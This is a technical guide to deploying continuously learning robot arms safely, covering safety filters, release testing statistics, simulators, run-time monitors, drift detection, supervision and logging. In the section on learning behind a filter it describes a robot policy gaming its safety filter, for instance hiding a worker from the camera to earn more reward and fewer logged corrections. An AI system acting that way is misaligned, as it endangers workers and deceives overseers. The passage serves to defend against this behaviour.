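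Agarwal's simulations included far more attempts and showed the drawback more clearly. With stationary obstacles, the filter that guarded all five parts of the arm cut the collision rate from 83% to 25%. But the share of attempts in which the arm avoided the obstacle and then failed the task rose from 1.5% to 22%. Overall success stayed about the same because some attempts that would have ended in collisions without the filter now succeeded.

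*VLSA* (2025) presents AEGIS, an earlier filter that Agarwal built on, and reports that it improved both safety and task success, since an arm that knocks things over in a cluttered scene often fails at its task too. In simulation, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter also improved both, raising the share of attempts without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2% and the success rate above that of the unfiltered policy. Their filter treats a held object as part of the arm, which would matter when a packing arm swings a bottle past a worker.

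Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, tested filters based on the separation distance, using an industrial UR10e arm that followed a programmed path. Their barrier function predicts how close the person and the arm would come if the arm braked now, accounting for whether the person is speeding up or slowing down. In a simulated run of just over four hours, the arm completed 41 laps with conventional separation monitoring. With a filter that could also slow the arm along its path and bend the path slightly, it completed 789 laps and reached 93% of the intended points. With a simpler filter, it completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of the points, because the filter pushed it far off its path.

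The conventional method almost stopped production in this comparison, which shows why companies want filters. But in the test with a real arm and a real person, the arm sometimes moved towards the person when they were already closer than the minimum separation, because the person had approached too quickly for it to reverse in time. Parma and colleagues report that the arm was braking or trying to move away at these moments, and they suggest a larger safety margin. They do not report how often this happened, so we cannot compare the violation rate with Agarwal's.

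### Where the guarantees stop

The mathematics guarantees safety only for the robot and surroundings that the filter's equations describe. Agarwal lists the conditions: the hazard must stay still, its shape and the robot's state must be known exactly, the robot must start in a safe position, and the arm must be able to carry out its commands continuously. The working system fully met none of these conditions, so Agarwal treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

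Better information about the obstacle reduced collisions only slightly in one set of simulations. The arm collided in 22% of attempts when the filter relied on cameras, and in 18% when Agarwal gave the filter the obstacle's exact shape and motion. The filter used the command to the gripper to estimate how the arm's links would move, but the simulated arm could move them differently. The filter also left the elbow and upper arm unguarded.

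Faster obstacles are harder to track. Agarwal's system updated the obstacle's position every quarter of a second. The simulated obstacles moved at 5 cm/s, so they travelled just over a centimetre between updates, but someone walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 40 cm. The filter can also protect the wrong object, as it did in 6 of 624 simulated attempts, when a vision-language model misnamed the hazard.

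Some hazards are difficult to express as distances. A filter that keeps the gripper away from a glass cannot help when the job is to pick the glass up, and a keep-out zone cannot stop a packing arm from squeezing a bottle of bleach too hard. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tries to learn rules for such hazards from written descriptions. In its simulated tests, filters that used camera images preserved task success less well than filters with perfect information about the scene, and collision rates remained high on a grabbing task and a wiping task. A learned filter also has its own weights, so if the developer retrains it on data from the fleet, learning can change the limit it sets.

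An assessor should also ask what happens when the filter finds no action that satisfies all its constraints. Agarwal's implementation records the event and carries out the policy's original action, so the robot loses this protection in the most difficult situations. Parma and colleagues' controller brakes as hard as it can, which is safer for an arm in open space. If their software cannot finish its calculation within 2 milliseconds, the arm repeats its previous command. This happened in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about once every eight minutes. A single repeat hardly matters, but a longer series would, so the safety controller should stop the arm if new commands fail to arrive.

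### Learning behind a filter

Agarwal and Wilkinson and colleagues used frozen policies, and Parma and colleagues used a programmed path, so none of these experiments tested a policy that kept training behind a filter. The likely effects of continued training follow from how the training methods work.

Suppose the packing arm's policy proposes to reach for the tray at 0.8 m/s while a worker is nearby. The filter cuts the speed to 0.2 m/s, and the arm packs the carton well. If the recording pairs the proposed speed with the success, a critic learns that 0.8 m/s works. Training then does not push the policy to slow down, and the policy may start proposing even higher speeds because the filter prevents the consequences. The policy would then be more dangerous than before if somebody loosened the filter or moved the policy to a site without one.

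If the recording pairs the success with the executed speed of 0.2 m/s, a method that copies successful actions can learn to move slowly near workers. This seems the better choice for copying, but a method that uses a critic may rate the faster movement too highly. The arm never reaches for the tray at 0.8 m/s with a worker nearby, so the recordings don't show what would happen. Developers can subtract a penalty proportional to the correction from the reward, which encourages the policy to propose movements that need no correction.

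The mismatch would affect a lot of data. In Agarwal's simulations, the filter changed about a quarter of all control steps.

Training can also teach the policy to exploit the filter's weaknesses. If the arm packs faster whenever the filter fails to detect the worker, movements that hide the worker from the camera will earn more reward. The policy might learn to hold a carton between the worker and the camera, even if nothing in its training represents a worker. The filter's log would then show fewer corrections, which would look like progress. A sensor that the filter does not use, such as the floor scanner, can show whether the worker was really further away.

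An investigator or assessor would need the following records to tell these cases apart:

- The proposed action and the executed action at every control step, and which layer made the change.
- The versions of the policy and the filter, the filter's settings, including α and all margins, and the checksum of the safety settings.
- The arm's measured speed and load, and its smallest distance from a person according to each sensor.
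- Every protective stop, and every moment when the filter had no valid action or missed its deadline.
- The total time the arm spent below the required separation distance, which *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* also measured in its experiments.

Developers should decide in advance how training will treat attempts interrupted by a protective stop. If the program discards them, the policy learns nothing from its most dangerous attempts. If it labels them as failures, the policy learns to avoid whatever triggered the stop, which may mean keeping away from the worker or merely staying out of the scanner's view.

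## Testing a new version before release

The safety controller's limits stay the same when the policy changes, but a new version can still make the arm drop bottles, pack the wrong goods, or move more roughly or less predictably without exceeding them. Each new version therefore needs its own tests. The steps below start with cheap tests where nobody can get hurt and end with ordinary work beside people. Before each step begins, the developer and the site's managers should decide what would halt it, because people who want to release a version can usually find a reason to excuse a bad result.

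### From candidate to fleet

1. Freeze the candidate. The developer stops training it and stores the weights with every setting that affects the robot's movements, such as β or λ and the version of the safety filter. Halt if a setting is missing, or if the checksum on a test robot differs from the one on file.
2. Replay recorded cases. The old and new versions receive the same camera images and joint angles from past attempts, including failures, near misses and attempts with people close by. Halt if the candidate proposes a movement near a person that is faster or closer than the agreed limit, or repeats a mistake that an earlier release had fixed.
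3. Test in simulation. Halt if the arm hits a simulated person, or if the candidate scores clearly below the old version in the same simulator.
4. Test on physical robots excluded from training. A dummy stands in for the worker, and testers alternate the two versions so that changes in light or wear affect both. Halt if the candidate fails the statistical test or breaks a limit on force or distance.
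5. Run it on a few working robots, at first with people out of reach. The other robots keep the old version, for comparison. Halt after any hard contact, or if protective stops, interventions or near misses rise above the agreed number.
6. Widen the release in stages, for example to 8, 32 and then 96 robots, with a minimum number of attempts at each stage. Halt for the same reasons, or if one robot or site does much worse than the rest.
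7. Keep the old version ready for rollback throughout steps 5 and 6 and after full release. Halt the release if a rehearsed rollback fails.

Replay can give grounds for rejecting a new version but not for approving it, because if the version proposes a different grasp from the recorded one, the recording does not show what would have happened next. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) also warns that a policy's error on recorded data poorly predicts whether it will succeed on a robot.

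Testing on more than one robot matters because supposedly identical robots differ. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, one version, trained on human corrections from eight robots, completed the phone-charging task in 43 of 60 trials (72%) on the first test robot and 28 of 60 (47%) on the second. A site that had tested only the first robot would have overestimated the second's success rate.

Releasing in stages limits the damage a bad version can do, but people may still get hurt before anyone notices. In the 96-robot run in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the fleet completed about 24 attempts a minute, or 15 per robot per hour. At that pace, an eight-hour shift yields 240 attempts with 2 robots, 960 with 8 and 3,840 with 32. Suppose the candidate has learned the direct path from the packing example and touches a person's hand once in 2,000 attempts. Running one shift at each of those sizes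 would produce about 2.5 contacts on average, compared with about six in a single shift if all 96 robots ran the candidate from the start.

### Rolling back

When someone orders a rollback, a robot may be holding a bottle above a worker's hand. The robots in Wang and colleagues' fleet changed policies only between attempts, and an attempt could last several minutes. If the new version is dangerous, the site has to stop the robots before changing the policy.

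Somebody must also pause the training program, or it will soon publish another version descended from the bad one, and the robots will load it. The developer should set aside all recordings made since the bad version arrived and keep them out of use until someone has checked them. If the robots keep a lasting memory of past attempts, they need the earlier memory back as well as the earlier weights.

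If the cartons or grippers have changed since the old version last ran, it may no longer suit the site and needs a short test before work resumes. Workers should also be told which of the robot's behaviors have changed back.

### How well simulators predict real results

Simulation is attractive because it takes few resources. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a world model, a neural network that generates the images a robot's camera would record after each movement. The model's ranking of eight policies closely matched their ranking on real robots, and the whole comparison took 100 hours of computing on H100 chips.

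Researchers usually check a simulator by running several policies both in it and on real robots, then calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, using 752 real picking tasks, and less certain agreement for opening and closing things. *X2Real* (2026) also reports 0.96 for general handling tasks, but 0.84 once precision tasks are included. In one precision task, a robot had to put a pair of glasses on a shelf. If it placed them badly, the legs could fold, a situation it had not met in training.

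A simulator can rank policies correctly and still get their success rates wrong. In *GSWorld* (2025), two policies succeeded in 50% and 55% of real attempts but only 41% and 43.5% of simulated ones. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in the simulator than in reality. Simulated success rates are therefore useful for comparing the old and new versions in the same simulator, but not for predicting the success rate on site.

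Successive versions of one policy may be too similar for a world model (a learned simulator) to rank. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) compared world-model scores with results from RoboArena, a crowd-sourced programme of real-robot tests. For six policies whose real average scores lay between 0.35 and 0.46, the correlation was only 0.05. A seventh policy had a far lower real score, 0.05, and including such an outlier can produce a high correlation even if the world model cannot rank the other six. A world model tuned to a single towel-folding task reached a correlation of 0.89, but using its predictions to plan the real tests only reduced the number of trials from 204 to 195.

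Simulators are also sometimes checked against little real-world data. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared its simulator with reality on one task and three policies. *PolaRiS* (2025) used six pairs of real and simulated environments, with 20 real trials per policy in each. The real scores are uncertain too, because a policy that succeeds in 18 of 20 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. *PolaRiS* also retrained every policy for 1,000 steps before testing it in simulation. That may be reasonable in research, but in a release test, the policy tested in simulation would have different weights from the one the robots will receive.

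*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends using paired real and simulated measurements instead of trusting realistic images. It also describes mean maximum rank violation, which weights the simulator's ranking mistakes by the real difference in score. For each policy, the tester finds the largest real difference between its score and that of any policy the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these differences over all policies. Suppose three policies really succeed 99%, 98% and 80% of the time, and the simulator swaps the first two. The largest differences are 1, 1 and 0 percentage points, so the average is 0.67. Swapping the last two instead would give 12, because the simulator would rank a policy above one that is 18 points better.

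### What a clean test proves

The best flower-arranging policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* failed once in 120 trials, a success rate of 99.2%. The paper calculates its 95% confidence intervals with the Wilson formula:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

If a policy fails once in 120 test attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from about 0.15% to 4.6%. The policy might fail as rarely as once in nearly 700 attempts or as often as once in 22.

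A version that passes every trial can still have a failure rate above zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

| To show a failure rate below | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
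|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Regression testing asks whether the new version is worse than the old one. Suppose that the old version succeeds 99% of the time and the new one 98%. The number of trials each version needs is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01² ≈ 1,800.

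The value 1.645 sets a one-sided 5% significance level, so the test wrongly flags 5% of versions that are no worse. The value 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real drop of this size four times out of five. With only 120 trials per version, the test would reliably detect a fall from 99% to about 93%, but would usually miss a fall to 98%.

A site that releases every new version unless it detects a drop in performance has an incentive to test too little, because a shorter test is less likely to detect a drop. It can instead require evidence that the new version's success rate is at most one percentage point lower. If both versions really succeed 99% of the time, this takes about 1,200 trials of each, and a shorter test will usually block the release. The site should also compare each candidate with the same older version. Otherwise, ten releases could each lower the success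 rate by 0.3 points, too little to notice, and leave it three points lower overall.

Testing several tasks requires more trials. If a policy does eight tasks and testers apply a separate 5% test to each, there is a 34% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. Dividing the 5% equally among the tasks solves this, but raises the number of trials needed for each task from 1,800 to about 3,300 per version. In Badithela and colleagues' method for ranking several policies, once a comparison is settled, its share of the permitted error passes to the comparisons still undecided. This method needed up to 50% fewer real trials than other rigorous methods, but after 5,106 trials it still could not separate five RoboArena policies with average scores between 0.40 and 0.46.

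### A new version every 50 training steps

Wang and colleagues' 16 robots completed 1,604 attempts in one eight-hour run, or about 200 an hour across all tasks. The paper doesn't report how long the 50 training steps between versions took. If they took ten minutes, each version would control about 33 attempts before the next replaced it, or roughly four for each of the eight tasks. Even if all 33 succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 9%.

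Running 1,800 trials of one version would take this fleet nine hours, during which the training program would publish another 54 versions. Running 30,000 would take 150 hours. The 96-robot fleet could run 30,000 trials in about 21 hours, but its whole training run produced only 9,834 attempts, spread across successive versions. Testing every version to these standards is impossible, but there are four main ways around the problem.

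The simplest approach is to release new versions less often. Practice robots can receive every update, while working robots receive one tested version a month. This assumes that the working robots can wait for improvements and that practice resembles their work closely enough. If the practice robots also receive fewer updates, the policy may learn less well. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that 16 robots packing phones had a success rate of 86.7% when they received a new version every 500 training steps and 80.0% when they received one every 1,500. A difference of that size could be due to chance.

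Another way is to test sequentially, which means checking the results after every trial and stopping once they are clear. Testers cannot do this with an ordinary fixed-size test. If they see no clear difference after 120 trials, then run 60 more and check again, they raise the risk of a false alarm. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) developed a test for pass-or-fail results that allows repeated checks. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

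Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the approach to partial credit. To look for a regression, testers start with X = 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiply it by

1 + ξ(r_old − r_new),

where the r's are the two versions' scores, between 0 and 1, and ξ, also between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each pair counts. The new version fails the test if X reaches 20, which is 1/0.05. With ξ = 0.5, X grows by half whenever the old version succeeds and the new one fails. It halves in the opposite case, and stays the same if both succeed or both fail. Eight results in a row against the new version, ignoring ties, would stop the test.

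On five real-robot tasks, sequential testing saved 16% to 25% of the 500 planned trials with pass-or-fail results and about 45% with partial credit. For cutting an apple, the test reached a conclusion after 29 trials per version with partial credit, but had reached none after 50 with pass-or-fail results. Both methods assume that trials are independent and come from the same mix of conditions, which would not be true if the old version were tested in the morning and the new one in the afternoon. They also save the most trials when the versions differ a lot. Even if sequential testing halved the 1,800 trials, testing one version would still take the 16 robots four and a half hours.

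A developer could also pool evidence across similar versions. Suppose that 30 successive versions each complete 1,000 attempts without a failure. The 30,000 clean attempts show that the average failure rate across all 30 versions is below about 1 in 10,000. But if the newest version fails once in 500 attempts on average, it still has a 14% chance of completing its own 1,000 without a failure. Pooling assumes that the versions behave alike in the situations that matter. Replaying recorded cases can support this assumption, but the recordings may not include rare dangerous situations.

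The last way is to assess the robot's fixed outer limits rather than each version. This takes no extra work when a new version arrives. It assumes that the limits cover every way the robot could injure someone, that engineers chose the right values for the site, and that training cannot alter them. For injuries, this is the most convincing of the four ways, because no practical number of trials could show a failure rate as low as safety functions must achieve. It does not check whether the robot still does its job, so the site also needs regression tests, preferably sequential ones on a few releases a year.

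### Measures that task success leaves out

A version can pass all these tests of task success and still be more dangerous than the one before. In the packing example, a version that took the direct path past the worker's hands would score better on a regression test. Success rates also don't show how the robot completed the task. In *X2Real*, a policy successfully moved a bowl and a spoon in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones. The real robot worked smoothly on the first try while the simulated one needed several, and near a worker each extra try is another chance of contact.

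Counting contacts with people is seldom practical. At one contact in 2,000 boxes, testers would need about 6,000 boxes for a 95% chance of seeing one. They can instead measure, for every box, how close the arm comes to the worker or to the dummy that replaces the worker in tests. If this distance has a standard deviation of 15 cm from box to box, a test with the same error rates as before would detect a 10 cm reduction after about 28 boxes per version. The direct path, which passes 50 cm closer, would be detectable within the first few boxes.

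Testers should record at least five measures alongside task success:

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force | The highest force and pressure in each attempt, and the part of the body or dummy that the arm touched | An average can hide one hard blow |
| Minimum distance | The smallest gap between a person and any part of the arm or its load, with the arm's speed at that moment | The sensor may miss a hidden hand |
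| Protective stops | The number per 1,000 attempts and the cause of each | The number also falls if people stay away or something blocks the scanner |
| Interventions | Every time a person takes over, and why | Rescued attempts can count as successes |
| Near misses | Every event that meets a written definition, such as the arm moving faster than 0.25 m/s within 20 cm of a hand | Staff may report fewer if they expect blame |

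Protective stops and near misses are easier to count than injuries, but detecting a change in their rate still takes a reasonable number of attempts. If protective stops double from 1% to 2% of attempts, detecting the change takes 1,800 attempts per version, the same as for a fall in success from 99% to 98%. A large jump would take far fewer attempts to detect.

As well as checking average distance and force, testers should set a minimum distance and a maximum force for every attempt, and halt the release if the new version breaks either limit. This is because a rare failure barely changes an average. For example, a new version might keep its usual 60 cm from the worker but come within 5 cm once in every 100 boxes. After 300 attempts without a breach, testers could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts would break a limit.

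Near misses are also only an indirect measure of injury risk. A version that comes close to people half as often, but moves twice as fast when it does, could injure more of them. Testers should therefore compare distance and speed together, and treat a drop in near misses as an improvement only if the remaining ones have not become more severe.

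## Supervising robots whose behaviour changes

A policy version that passes its tests can still fail in ways too rare for the tests to show, and its working conditions keep changing after release. People on site therefore need to notice when the robots' behaviour gets worse and be able to intervene. When many robots share a policy, these people need control over its updates as well as over the robots.

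### Stopping a robot and stopping the learning

Suppose a worker sees a packing arm swing past her hands and presses its stop button. The arm stops, but the other 95 arms in the fleet keep running the same policy. The training program also keeps running and may soon publish another version with the same fault. That version could reach the robots within a minute.

A site needs a separate control for each of these, and it should decide in advance who may use them. The table shows one possible way to divide this authority.

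| Power | Who holds it | What keeps running afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one robot | Anyone nearby | The same policy on the other robots, and the training |
| Stop every robot that runs a given version | The shift supervisor | The training, which can still publish new versions |
| Block new versions | The shift supervisor or the developer | The version already on the robots |
| Pause training | The shift supervisor or the developer | The robots, on their current version |
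| Restart a robot | A trained operator who has checked the scene | – |
| Restart training or updates | The site manager and the developer together | – |

Restarting needs more care than stopping, because a mistaken stop usually sets the work back by only a few cartons. A robot may also restart with a different policy. If it loads the latest version at the start of each attempt, a robot stopped at 14:10 and restarted at 14:30 could be running a policy that nobody on site has seen. The restart screen should show the version and offer the last accepted one by default.

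Automatic restarts need a limit too. In the 96-robot run in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, one robot lost contact with a sensor in its base, but its software restarted and it was collecting data again within 13 minutes. The system allows unlimited restarts of a robot's control program. That works for a lost connection, but after a person has pressed stop, the software should wait for a person to release the robot.

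Stop commands sent through software can also get stuck. The same paper explains that an ordinary message to a busy robot would wait until the robot finished its working loop, so the system sends commands to remove or replace a control program through a separate channel. A stop button should bypass both channels and act directly on the safety controller.

The supervisor's screen should show which version each robot is running and when the robot received it, next to the robot's recent alarms, protective stops and interventions. If four robots develop the same fault within an hour, the supervisor can see at once whether they share an update.

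### Run-time monitors

Nobody can watch every arm closely, so developers add software that raises an alarm when an attempt seems to be going wrong. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) gives a standard definition. The monitor calculates a score s(τ_t) from everything the robot has observed and done up to time t, and a higher score means that the attempt looks less like a normal success. The alarm time is

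T = the first t at which s(τ_t) > δ,

where δ is a threshold that the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches failures earlier but interrupts more attempts that would have succeeded. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful attempts in which the alarm goes off.

The best monitors catch most failures in experiments. *OGAM* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks which objects in the image the policy's network gives most weight to. Across four policies, it detected 87% to 100% of failures and stopped 3% to 5% of attempts that would have succeeded. It typically stopped a failing attempt after 5 to 12 seconds. Rewording the instructions, with the scene unchanged, was enough to cause the failures. All four policies carried out the ten standard instructions, but one policy's success rate fell to 48% when they were reworded.

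Different signals detect different failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether the robot's successive plans are consistent with each other and uses a vision-language model to judge its progress. The consistency check alone caught 99% of erratic failures, in which the robot's planned movements keep changing. The vision-language model is there to catch failures in which the robot moves smoothly but makes no progress. Together, the two checks caught every failure, with false alarms in 13% of successful attempts. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) also found that two signals were more reliable than one. Of its two signals, the one that reacted earlier did well when a robot endlessly retried the same action or made a default movement that did not fit the scene.

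Monitors do worse in situations unlike those used to set their thresholds. *MOON* (2026) tested a monitor on software that navigates buildings by following written directions. The researchers set the threshold in buildings from the training data, aiming for false alarms in 10% of successful attempts, and then tested it in new buildings. On one benchmark, the monitor raised false alarms in 13% of successful attempts and missed 43.7% of failures.

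Learning can cause the same problem even when the robot stays in the same building. If the packing arm finds a faster way to fold flaps, a monitor tuned to the old movements may flag the new ones as a fault. Developers should therefore reset the monitor's threshold for each version, but under continuous updating the next version may arrive before they have enough data to do so.

### Whether to act on an alarm

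An accurate alarm can still waste more time than it saves. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of simulated robots at many points during their attempts and restarted from those points 128,340 times. Each time, they either let the policy continue or first made the robot pause, release what it held and pull back.

One policy failed 66 times. In 14 of these failures, there was at least one point from which continuing had a reasonable chance of success. Adding the recovery movement as an option raised the number to 34. In the other 32, neither response had a reasonable chance at any point. Alarms also often came too late. Among failures that were recoverable by continuing, every monitor raised more than half of its alarms after the last recoverable point.

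The researchers also worked out how many false alarms a site can afford if it stops and resets the robot after each alarm:

f* = [p/(1 − p)] × d × c(T_f − t_d) / K

Here p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures the monitor detects, and T_f − t_d is the number of steps saved by stopping a failing attempt early. c is the cost of each step, and K is the cost of a false alarm, including the reset and the repeated attempt.

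In one test, 13.7% of attempts failed, and the monitor detected 88% of the failures, saving 87 steps each time. If a reset counts as 1, each step counts as about 0.001 and a false alarm as about 1.24. The formula then gives f* = 1.0%, so acting on the alarms helps only if fewer than 1.0% of successful attempts trigger one. The target false-alarm rate was 5% and the actual rate was 7.25%, so the site would have done better to ignore the alarms. Even for a detector that recognised every failure immediately, the limit would be only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts.

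Successful learning makes this harder. If the policy in that test improved until it failed in only 2% of attempts, and the monitor stayed the same, the acceptable rate would fall to about 0.15%. A monitor is most useful when the policy is doing badly, for example after a faulty update. In the simulations, only one monitor saved anything, and it did so on policies the researchers had deliberately weakened.

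These losses include time and resets but not injuries. A site can accept many more false alarms if each one only slows the arm for two seconds when someone is nearby. Replacing the reset with the recovery movement cut the extra losses from alarms to between a third and a thirteenth of their previous size, but did not make any monitor clearly worthwhile on the stronger policies.

Buyers should also check what a monitor's accuracy score measures. Every failure in these simulations ended when the time limit ran out, so a program that only counted elapsed time could separate failures from successes perfectly. A timer that stopped late attempts also cost less than one of the monitors. These simulated timeouts are a poor guide to failures such as dropped bottles or blows, so a site should keep its own record of how often each alarm was useful.

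### Drift that no single alarm catches

A policy can change too slowly for anyone to notice the trend from these alarms, because each one looks like an isolated event. Suppose the packing arm passes an average of 60 cm from a worker's hands, with a standard deviation of 15 cm, and an alarm sounds when the gap is below 10 cm. If updates gradually reduce the average to 50 cm, the alarm sounds for about one box in 260 instead of one in 2,300.

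A running total reveals the change sooner. After each box, the software calculates

S_new = max(0, S_old + (60 − D) − 7.5),

where D is the smallest distance in centimetres. Boxes at the usual distance tend to pull S back towards zero, while a run of closer passes makes it grow. If the site investigates whenever S exceeds 120, it will notice a fall to 50 cm after about 40 boxes on average. False alarms would occur about once in 19,000 boxes, assuming the distances vary independently and follow a bell curve. With 96 arms packing 60 boxes an hour each, that is still one every three hours or so, so a large fleet needs a higher threshold or a combined total for all robots running the same version.

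The reference has to stay fixed, as in release tests, so the 60 in the formula should be the usual distance for the last version the site approved, not the previous week's average.

Drift can also come from the surroundings. For example, the worker may have started standing closer to the tray. Keeping a few robots on the approved version, doing the same work, helps to distinguish this from a change in the policy. If the distance shrinks on those robots too, the policy is probably not the cause.

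Each robot also needs to be compared with its own past behaviour. In the 96-robot run, the median length of an attempt ranged from 0.6 minutes on one robot to 4.2 minutes on another, so a fleet average could hide a large change on a single robot. The same running total works for arm speed, filter corrections and interventions. A fall in interventions needs checking because the operators may have stopped paying attention.

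### How many robots one person can supervise

In the 16-robot trial by Wang and colleagues, operators decided when to take over a robot, but the paper does not report how often they did. *SOP*, which describes an earlier system with ten robots, reports throughput that excludes the time operators spent resetting scenes, so its figures do not measure how much work the robots saved.

In the 96-robot run, the robots made about 24 attempts a minute. Operators had to judge whether each attempt succeeded and carry out a reset for each one, while also watching for danger. They did not correct the robots' movements. Local faults were rare by comparison, occurring once every 22 minutes, or once in roughly 530 attempts.

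Outside the lunch break, about 65 robots were working at any moment. Only about one of the 31 idle robots was stopped by a fault, and most of the others were probably waiting for a reset. But incidents that began with a computer or network fault lasted a median of 15 minutes, and one hardware fault lasted 72 minutes.

The table estimates the work that one robot creates per hour. The number of attempts and the fault rate come from the 96-robot run. The times per task, the alarm rate and the failure rate are assumptions.

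| Work per robot-hour | Practice robot | Robot in service |
|---|---|---|
| Judging and resetting 15 attempts, 30 seconds each | 7.5 minutes | None |
| One fault every 22 robot-hours, 15 minutes each | 0.7 minutes | 0.7 minutes |
| False alarms on 5% of attempts, 1 minute each | 0.75 minutes | 0.75 minutes |
| Helping after 2% of attempts fail, 2 minutes each | Included in resets | 0.6 minutes |
| Total | 8.9 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
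| Robots per person, if 42 minutes of each hour are available | 4 | 20 |

Twenty robots would be too many for one supervisor if alarms needed an immediate response. The supervisor would be busy about two thirds of the time, so about two thirds of new alarms would have to wait. If only one alarm in five is to wait, the supervisor can be busy for only 12 minutes an hour, which allows about five robots. Anything that could injure someone within seconds should trigger an automatic stop, however many supervisors there are.

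The calculation also assumes that people stay alert. Psychologists have found that people watching for rare events miss more of them as time passes, often within the first half hour. If a supervisor were watching 20 packing arms that all took the direct path past workers' hands, a contact would happen about every 80 minutes, with only ordinary packing in between.

None of these fleet trials measured operators' attention directly. The closest evidence comes from an earlier stage of *Learning from Fleet Experience*, when the robots learned from human corrections. Beyond a certain fleet size, adding robots stopped improving performance on two of the tasks and made it worse on stool assembly. The researchers suggest that people's limited capacity to monitor and correct the robots may have been a cause, but the data also changed with fleet size, which could have affected the results. A site can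 measure attention directly by occasionally playing a recorded fault on the supervisor's screen and timing the response.

### Workers who teach the robot

Some companies want the people who work beside a robot to train it. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’*, an article based on a media release, describes robots that workers teach by showing them a task, watching them try it and correcting them on the spot. Reimagine Robotics trained robots at a plastics business to tend 3D printers overnight, including removing print beds and operating latches. The customer's staff then used the system to automate washing, curing and drying.

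The approach has clear advantages because the person doing the job often knows best what the robot is getting wrong. But a correction that alters the robot's later behaviour modifies the machine, even if it takes two minutes and involves no coding. The article does not say who may teach the robots, how the company catches bad corrections or what co-workers are told.

Suppose a worker on the evening shift teaches the packing arm to lift bottles over the tray, because they keep catching on the carton. The arm drops fewer bottles. The next morning, another worker reaches across the tray as usual and finds the arm above her hand. The lesson made sense for packing, and only someone who knew the morning routine would have seen the danger.

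A site could let trained workers correct a task within the space, speed and load that the safety controller already permits. A new tool, a heavier load or a wider reach would need an engineer. The site should record who taught each correction and apply it to only one robot at first, away from other people, until a second person has watched it. The robot should then repeat its older tasks, because the correction may have changed those too. Workers should see the new movement before the next shift, because a note saying "improved bottle handling" would not tell them how the robot now moves.

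Corrections from one person can also make a policy worse. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, human corrections collected on a single robot sometimes lowered success on the three harder tasks. The researchers suspect that the policy had adapted too closely to that robot's surroundings and its operator's habits.

They also filtered the corrections. They discarded the start of each takeover, when operators tend to hesitate or move abruptly, and during training they left out the examples that the policy reproduced least accurately. However, they point out that a poor match with the policy does not mean that the human was wrong. An automatic filter of this kind cannot replace the second person, because it could discard a good correction that is unusual or keep a dangerous one that resembles what the robot already does.

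### The minimum log

An investigator needs to know what the robot did, which policy chose the movement and what had taught the policy to choose it. The log should contain at least the following, with all clocks synchronised:

| Record | What it lets an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| Policy version and settings, at every action | Which robots were running the same policy |
| Camera images, joint positions, forces and distances to people | What happened, and what the robot could detect |
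| Proposed and executed action | Whether the policy or another layer chose the movement |
| Filter corrections, alarms and protective stops | Which protections acted, and when |
| Interventions, lessons, stops and restarts, with names | What people did, and on whose authority |
| Training data used for each version | Where the behaviour may have come from |

Existing systems produce some of these records. Wang and colleagues' system gives each state of the training data a version number. If the developer stores that number with every policy it publishes, an investigator can trace a policy to the recordings used to train it.

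Training records alone are not enough for investigating accidents, because developers design them for learning. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, each robot's recording stays at the robot site until the attempt is over and an operator has judged it. If the control program crashes halfway, the recording disappears. Losing one recording hardly affects training, but it could be the one that shows how an arm hit somebody. The robot should therefore save its log continuously to separate storage, and the log should survive both crashes and restarts.

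Storage limits how much data a site can keep. One phone-packaging attempt takes up about 1.6 gigabytes, so the 9,834 attempts in the 96-robot run would fill roughly 15 terabytes. A site could keep the small records, such as versions, actions and distances, for the robot's whole working life. It could delete most video after a few weeks but keep everything recorded around stops, near misses and complaints.

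### From a stop to renewed learning

Suppose the site approved version 208 of the packing policy, but a configuration mistake sends version 212 to all 96 arms at 13:50. The new version often takes the direct path past workers' hands, and at 14:10 an arm touches someone.

1. The arm stops on contact, and the worker gets help. Nobody restarts the arm or clears the scene.
2. The supervisor sees that every robot is running version 212, stops them all and blocks further updates. The developer pauses training. Speed matters because the recording may reach the training program within a minute. If the box was packed correctly, an operator may have marked the attempt as a success.
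3. The developer copies the logs and notes the state of the training data before any software restarts. The site looks for other close passes since 13:50.
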